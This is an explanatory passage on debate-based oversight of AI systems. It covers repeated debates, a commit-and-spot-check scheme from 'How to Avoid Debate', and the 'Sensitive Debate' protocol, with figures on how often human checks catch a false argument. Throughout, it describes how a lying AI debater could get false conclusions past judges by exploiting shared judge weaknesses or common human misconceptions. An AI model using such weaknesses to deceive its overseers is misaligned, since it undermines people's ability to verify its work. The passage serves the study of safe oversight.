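The sketch also proposes debating each finished research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of exposing a false paper, only about one in 1,000 false papers would survive ten debates. But if 5% of false papers exploit a weakness in the judge that is present in every debate, at least 5% will survive no matter how many debates the developers run. UK AISI does not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

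### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

Later theory describes more precisely what an argument needs to tolerate errors, but saving human time can make each answer more important. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect to reach the correct decision, and finds that very few human judgments can be enough. If a verdict depends on a single answer, though, one human mistake can reverse it.

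*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a scheme with no opposing debater. An AI system works out every question it would ask people in making its argument, along with the answers it expects. It commits to this list with a cryptographic code, so it cannot change it later, and proves that its conclusion follows from the answers. The developers then ask people a random sample of the questions.

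The method requires a robust argument, meaning one whose conclusion would stay the same if any fraction ε of the answers changed. About 2/ε random checks give a good chance of catching a false conclusion, which is about 20 checks when ε is 10%.

Here ε applies only to the questions in one argument, so developers don't need to know what people are normally asked. They do need people to be mostly right about this argument. Random checks can't establish that, because they compare the AI's answers with people's answers. Human errors also use up some of the tolerance. If people are wrong on 6% of the questions in an argument that can tolerate 10%, only 4% is left for the AI's false answers, and the developers need about 50 checks instead of 20.

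Chen and colleagues suggest making arguments more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods remove random mistakes but don't help much with a misconception that most people hold however the question is worded. Which realistic tasks are robust enough for the method remains an open question.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the opponent and lets him win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Suppose Alice says an assumption is justified because most of 99 papers support it. If she claims that exactly 50 do, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob, her opponent, can object on that ground. If she claims that 66 do and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support the assumption. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a 26% chance of finding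 a false claim, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

The judge still has to recognise the false claim. If 12 of the 17 would fool judges, Bob's chance falls to about 8%, and if all 17 would, it falls to zero. The protocol has no equivalent of Irving's rejection rule, since the judge's last answer decides who wins.

Honest debaters need protection from the judge's errors too. In a three-level argument like this one, a lying Alice may lose as few as 1.7% of debates, so developers would have to run the debate many times and treat a single loss as evidence of a lie. If judges are wrong on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice would also lose about 1% of the time, and it could take thousands of debates to tell her from a liar. If Bob knew where judges go wrong, he could steer an honest Alice towards those questions and beat her more often.

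Li and colleagues prove that, for arguments of this kind, no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only query. They doubt that anyone could fully "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave room for weaker assumptions about how people judge. Experiments that identify which kinds of question mislead people might supply such assumptions.
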